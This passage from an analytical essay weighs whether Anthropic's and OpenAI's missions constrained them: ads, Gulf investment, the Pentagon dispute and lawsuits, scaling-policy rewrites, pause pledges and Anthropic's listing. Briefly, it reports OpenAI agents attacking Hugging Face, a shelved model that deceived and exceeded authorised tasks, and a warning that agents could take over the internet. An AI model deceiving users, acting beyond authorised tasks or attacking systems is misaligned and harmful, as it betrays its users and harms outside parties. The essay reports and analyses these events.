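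The appeal to access has some merit, because somebody has to pay for the free version. But almost any internet company with so many free users would have sold ads, and most would have given a similar reason, so the mission mainly served to justify the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after the ads launched. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so that is at most a dollar a year per weekly user. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported no effect on consumer trust, based on measures OpenAI chose itself.

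Anthropic publicly refused to run ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are sleeping badly. An assistant without advertisers would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads that don't influence the answers reward a company for keeping people talking, when the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic's best argument is that advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI's promises describe its current ads, and by August it was planning new formats and "more native ways" for businesses to reach users.

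Anthropic gave up little by refusing ads, however. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. At OpenAI's early ad revenue per user, a chatbot with 100 million weekly users would make about $100 million a year from ads, though that rate will probably rise. Anthropic also gained publicity from the refusal through a Super Bowl campaign against ads in chatbots. The campaign cost millions, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Anthropic also didn't rule out ads permanently, promising only to be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach".

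Both companies said that wider access to AI was part of their mission, but they reached opposite conclusions about ads. Their decisions would have been easier to predict from how each company already made its money than from this shared goal.

### Money from the Gulf

In a leaked Slack message in July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* reports that he accepted this would probably enrich "dictators" and called that "a real downside". But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He argued that the Gulf had about $100 billion of capital, that Anthropic needed money on that scale to stay at the frontier, and that the investment would be "purely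 financial".

This was a change for Anthropic, which had earlier turned down Saudi money on security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the message with Amodei's earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

Amodei made the same case for raising capital that OpenAI made in 2019, but applied it to investors he disliked. If Anthropic's mission requires it to be at the frontier, the mission can justify taking money from nearly anyone who doesn't ask for control. Investors without votes still have some influence, because a company that expects to need more money has a reason not to annoy them. In Amodei's favour, he didn't pretend to his staff that the decision was a good deed. Nobody outside the company can say how much refusing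 would have harmed Anthropic, since that depends on how much it could have raised elsewhere.

### Customers with Chinese owners

Less than two months later, Anthropic turned down revenue by barring any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer.

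Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned firms would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". It adds that no American AI company had limited its sales in this way before. By February 2026 Amodei put the cost at "several hundred million dollars" and described the customers as firms "linked to the Chinese Communist Party". Both descriptions make the decision sound slightly more significant than it did in September, when Anthropic barred companies because of who owned them, whether or not they had any connection to the party.

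Even the lower figure is a substantial cost, and no law required Anthropic to accept it. Its competitors had not done the same, so this looks like a case of the company's principles constraining it. Anthropic did get something in return, because it also wanted, as any AI company would, to stop Chinese competitors from training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

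If the danger is that authoritarian governments will have powerful AI, it makes sense to be stricter about customers than about investors, because a customer gets to use the model while a financial investor gets a share of the profits. A company could therefore take a Gulf state's money and refuse to sell to a Chinese company without being inconsistent, although the state could also use its profits to buy AI.

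### What Anthropic would not sell to the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards at the same time.

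Anthropic had already given the military looser terms than it gave the public. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model after handing it over.

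In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei also told officials they could use Claude to automate missile defence, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered every Pentagon AI contract to include the "any lawful use" wording.

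Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy, without a warrant, records of where Americans go and what they read online. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. The government could therefore do much of what he feared while keeping a promise to obey the law.

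He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mostly because of reliability. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's models made too many mistakes, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. If models became reliable enough, Anthropic could drop this limit without changing its principles.

### The sanctions

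Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until five o'clock that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly two days later that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Claude a danger to national security while also claiming it was essential.

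At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have covered a large part of the American economy. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as requiring contractors to stop using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon.

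The two sides were still negotiating that day. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Soon afterwards he announced on X that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reports.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the wording that Anthropic refused, which lets the military use its models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes Department policy, though OpenAI says the contract holds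 the Pentagon to the policies in force when they signed.

OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It would run the models on its own cloud service, with its own filters and security-cleared staff, so it could check what the military was doing. This is a good point, given that Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude. OpenAI also claimed that a model in the cloud cannot power autonomous weapons. This is less convincing, since a weapon with a data link could receive targets from a distant computer.

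OpenAI's original contract with the Pentagon ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. On 2 March the two parties added a ban on "intentionally" tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased data. This addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The ban covers only intentional tracking, but it goes further than a general promise to obey the law.

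State Department official Jeremy Lewin said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach a deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer all laboratories the same terms, and it opposed the designation. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

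By May, seven companies had signed "any lawful use" contracts for classified work, according to the news site NCT, which cited *The Guardian*. The companies included Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) reports that in its complaint, Anthropic began from its founding belief that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest, and accused the government of retaliating against it for expressing that belief. The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review actions under that law, so Anthropic filed a petition there the same day.

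Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the sanctions while the San Francisco case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary.

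Much of Lin's reasoning concerned whether officials had really feared sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought Michael's email was hard to reconcile with that claim. The government's interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cyber defence, was also hard to reconcile with it. Officials were discussing the model with the company within weeks of the ban.

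Lin ruled on retaliation and procedure. She did not decide whether the military should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had limited, or whether a company should be able to forbid such uses. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile, because the law he applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, whereas the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary". He relied on the facts that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and that there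 had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

Lin had found some of the same facts much less worrying. One refusal happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. Before the sanctions, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

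The judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. Michael's email supports both judges in part. If he had seriously feared sabotage, he probably would not have been close to signing a contract the day after the designation. But his willingness to sign once the wording was right suggests that the Pentagon's objection was to the wording. The boycott that Hegseth announced is much harder to explain as a dispute over wording, because a supplier's refusal of a contract term is no reason to stop it from selling to everyone else.

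Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options after the September ruling. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios had expected the government to appeal against Lin's judgment, but it is unclear whether the government has done so.

### What the refusal cost

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so losing it cost Anthropic up to $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin that the sanctions could cost it far more, billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was asking for an urgent injunction, and the injunction came within a month. Still, some of the damage has lasted. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means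 For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, which is more than the ruling required.

Nobody has published a figure for the customers Anthropic gained. The outsiders who filed briefs supporting it in Washington give some idea of the effect on its reputation. They included 149 former judges, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google, the kind of people Anthropic tries to hire, also filed in support. Parts of the government also still wanted its models, and Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that some officials said so privately in March.

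Those benefits were hard to foresee on 26 February, when Amodei knew only what Hegseth had threatened. The refusal is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's mission constrained it than the decision to hold back the first Claude, which is known mostly from Amodei's own account. The two limits had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start, and the company kept them after a specific threat, even though it was weakening its pledge to pause development in the same weeks. Its main competitors all signed. Their leaders included Altman and Musk, who had also warned publicly about AI, so a mission of that kind was not enough to make a company refuse.

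But the constraint was narrow. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. According to Abiri, the American military was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran after the ban.

### Whether a company should set such limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". The Pentagon also worried about needing Anthropic's permission during an attack. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

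A company has less of a veto when its customer can easily switch to another supplier. Switching was not easy in February. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes a senior official admitting that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. But Hegseth told Amodei in their meeting that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. By June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it could not stop the military from doing anything it could do with another vendor's product.

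Abiri praises Anthropic for resisting but raises a more serious objection. He argues that legislatures and treaties should determine whether AI helps choose bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also points out that the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long statement of the values Claude should have, does not govern the models Anthropic builds for the military.

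He is right that a chief executive's conscience is a poor substitute for a law, because it protects the public only while that person is in charge and the customer has no other supplier. That is a reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have signed. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" is also making a private decision, to allow any surveillance that lawmakers have not yet forbidden. Anthropic's public argument about that gap in the law may have contributed to the ban on tracking Americans with purchased data that is now in OpenAI's contract. However, the ban applies to only one supplier, and the Pentagon and OpenAI can change it without asking Congress.

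## Promises to pause or slow down, 2023 to 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use that week, which were much narrower than the promise it dropped, and nothing suggests that the two decisions were connected. By the end of the year Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

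### How the 2023 policy worked

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

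Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have security against theft in place before it trained a level 3 model, because a thief could strip out the model's safety training for less than 1 per cent of its original training cost. It also had to have protections against misuse in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release for as long as either set was not ready.

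A model can become dangerous partway through training, so Anthropic also needed to know when to stop training. It planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would be dangerous. If that point is 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onwards. A model that just passes at 99 units would next be tested at 396 and fail, so training would stop well before 600.

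Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", during which customers would keep the models they already had. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but said that a competitor's carelessness would not justify an exception. In a footnote, it said it would judge the danger of its models without counting what other companies' models could already do, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

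Few promises by an AI company have been this specific. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expected the level 3 safeguards to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

### The first changes

That forecast was about right. Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company did not have to pause, and it describes the costs as reasonable. The mission constrained Anthropic modestly here, because twenty months earlier the company had committed to safeguards that it then had to spend money building.

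But Anthropic had already begun to loosen the policy. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the total risk, an excuse it had specifically rejected in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, date the wider exception to the second version, in October 2024. The promise to pause was therefore conditional for its last sixteen months, though many people who cited it did not realise this.

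Anthropic made a smaller change in the same month that it activated level 3. Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic calls the revision minor, and it may have been, but the timing suggests that the company found the broader standard hard to meet.

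### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moves several of its former commitments to the recommendations.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No general promise; delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
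| Safeguards already in place | Level 3 for models that could help people with basic training make weapons | Level 3 or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | A minimum requirement once AI can dramatically speed up AI development | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case for safety once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job; stronger security at a higher threshold | One threshold: a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
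| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Left out |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly still undefined | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it must say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the earlier footnote, Anthropic could have made the same argument without the Trust's approval.

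In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, defined by the threshold for AI research in the table, and it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

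The appendix doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic's promise to match the others doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless, and its promise to use its lead doesn't apply if the race is close. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote in November, so the appendix may never require Anthropic to delay anything.

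### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that safety depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

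This is a serious argument against a pause lasting years, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few weeks or months, after which the company would still be near the frontier. The argument also depends on nobody responding to the pause. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that a pause by a leading developer would be a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments to act. Losing money would have made the warning more believable.

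Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised not to use them as an excuse. The change by 2026 was that the next safeguards would be harder to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need the government's help. It also said that its tests had given ambiguous results and that Washington had lost interest in regulation.

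Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the promise just when it might have begun to constrain the company, and the timing supports them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the job of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling out that ability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the required security and had just published a report much like the written case it would have needed. The next threshold would have been far more expensive to meet, because it required security that could stop a state from stealing the model. Anthropic said openly that it had chosen to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

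Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had left the promise in place but used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risks of its own models. They concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow.

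That is a good defence of changing the policy in 2026, but not of how Anthropic benefited from it before then. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic gave people the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct it. For more than two years the promise helped Anthropic's reputation, and probably its recruitment, but it never stopped a model and constrained the company far less than people believed.

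OpenAI included a comparable clause in its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025. It said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This minimum is useful only if the other developer has reasonable safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be stronger than those of a developer with none. Anthropic's 2025 footnote contained no such minimum and could apply before a competitor had released anything, but Anthropic did promise to press the American government for regulation.

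### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic has revised the RSP several times since February. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, though it already had that freedom. Version 3.2, later that month, made a more useful change by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

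Anthropic has also met some of the goals on its roadmap. One was to build an internal system that attacks its safeguards and finds at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress, so a goal met early may have been too easy, though in February it had only "moderate confidence" that it could meet this one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a newer goal, from 19 October, is to propose policies on the speed of AI development.

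### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In July OpenAI agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing and said it did not mean halting progress.

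He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The July attack also worried him. He thought that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

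Amodei also defended his decision not to support a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this. His argument is reasonable for alignment research, but extra time in 2023 would also have let governments write laws and companies improve their security.

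His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get lasting, employee-like access to each leading company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to the evaluators. The rest depended on competitors and governments, partly because some agreements between competitors to slow down might be illegal without the government's support. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises, but they do not slow it down. So in September Anthropic still held its February position that it would not slow down alone.

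That changed on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November until at least January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models. For 14 days after training each such model, the company would not use it to help make future models more capable.

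Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh adds that the pause in releases would last until the company had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current, so it had not written the pause into the policy.

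The training delay probably required the largest sacrifice of these steps. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his description of six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay is also evidence against a broad reading of Anthropic's argument in February, because the company evidently thought it could stop for at least six weeks, with no promise from anyone else, and stay close enough to the frontier to do its safety research.

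The 14-day wait is much less demanding. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic takes six months to develop each new model, a two-week wait adds at most about 8 per cent to that time, and researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. The wait may still be useful as a test of whether a company can keep its researchers from using its best model.

Amodei also proposed a law to cover the steps that Anthropic would not take alone. It would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Williams and Freund had complained in the spring that a company which blamed its competitors for its weaker promises ought to push harder for regulation, and this proposal largely meets that complaint. Amodei still rejected stopping AI development altogether, but added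 that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He gave no test that outsiders could use to judge whether the company had reached that point.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for leading the industry while asking it to slow down is still the "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

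The spread of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by March 2026 Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic published first and others copied its approach, but some of the credit belongs to governments, which were also pressing for frameworks and obtained promises from many companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

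Imitation can also make companies less careful. Williams and Freund worried that competitors would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that Anthropic leads by building ever more powerful models, so its competitors have to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He believes that even the best current practices are inadequate, so better practices at every company would not make up for the faster race. Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works, though less well, for a company that is not in the lead.

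Whether Anthropic's influence is good on balance therefore depends on how much risk its example removes and how much its competition adds, and nobody has measured either. Amodei points out that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports his claim, but it is little help in comparing the two effects, because none of Anthropic's main competitors followed its example.

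### How others responded

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Nadella agreed with the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, did not. Agreeing committed the other companies to very little, because limits on progress would apply only once everyone had accepted them. Companies behind Anthropic could even have benefited if Anthropic, as the leader, slowed down first. Musk had also backed a pause in 2023 while starting his own AI company.

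In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that it wants the government to make its competitors adopt practices it already follows. He is especially sceptical of the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large. Evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may also hope to be hired by the company they are judging. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

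Karpf is right that Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement when it likes. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair. Even in September, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and his November proposal would let testers block a model. A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still be worth adopting, since any rule based on good practice favours companies that already follow it.

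Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the threshold Anthropic set in February, a doubling of progress, though Anthropic has since reworded the threshold and METR may have measured something different. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before it listed its shares. METR's finding was a useful warning to the public about the speed of AI progress, but investors may also have taken it as a sign that Anthropic's models were very good.

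### What the companies did that autumn

Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September, ahead of a planned October release, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

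OpenAI shelved a finished model when competitors were close behind, even though doing so was expensive. Its mission may explain the decision, particularly since its Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release, though it is unclear whether the committee was involved. But a company without a mission would also have had good reasons to hold this model back. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and after the July attack another incident could have seriously harmed OpenAI. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that its mission was the reason.

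Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, between Amodei's two essays and ten days before it listed its shares. This broke no promise, since pacing allows new models and Anthropic had committed itself only to evaluators. But Anthropic already had a new flagship model on sale when it announced its pause in general releases three weeks later, so the pause cost it less. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day. If they were right that the delays would cost the company little, the delays were a smaller sacrifice, though they may still make its next model safer.

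On 16 November, California also sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A state could make that allegation against any company whose carelessness caused foreseeable harm, whatever its mission. It is unclear whether the suit also relies on OpenAI's mission or on the commitments it made to California in 2025. Those commitments could support a different claim, that OpenAI's directors let commercial interests influence a decision about safety, which its certificate of incorporation forbids. To prove that, California would need evidence of what the directors considered, which is much harder to get than evidence that the safeguards failed.

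## Going public with a mission, 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, three days after California sued OpenAI. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the listing came almost exactly three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and asked who at Anthropic could say no when safety and profit conflict.

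The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board and hold no shares in the company. But the trustees can't win a serious dispute with management without the support of a director whom the founders' side has accepted. The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of shareholders' votes support them.

### The trust before the listing

Lawyers who worked on the trust called its design "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees with no financial stake would choose directors, and a large majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees. The required majority would grow over time, because the lawyers thought the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this check a "kill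 switch" that lets investors get rid of the trustees.

For three years, outsiders could not read the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, was still working out the trust's powers from the company's certificate of incorporation, and asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Anthropic filed it with its prospectus on 26 October, so the public learned much more about the trust from the listing than it had from the company's mission.

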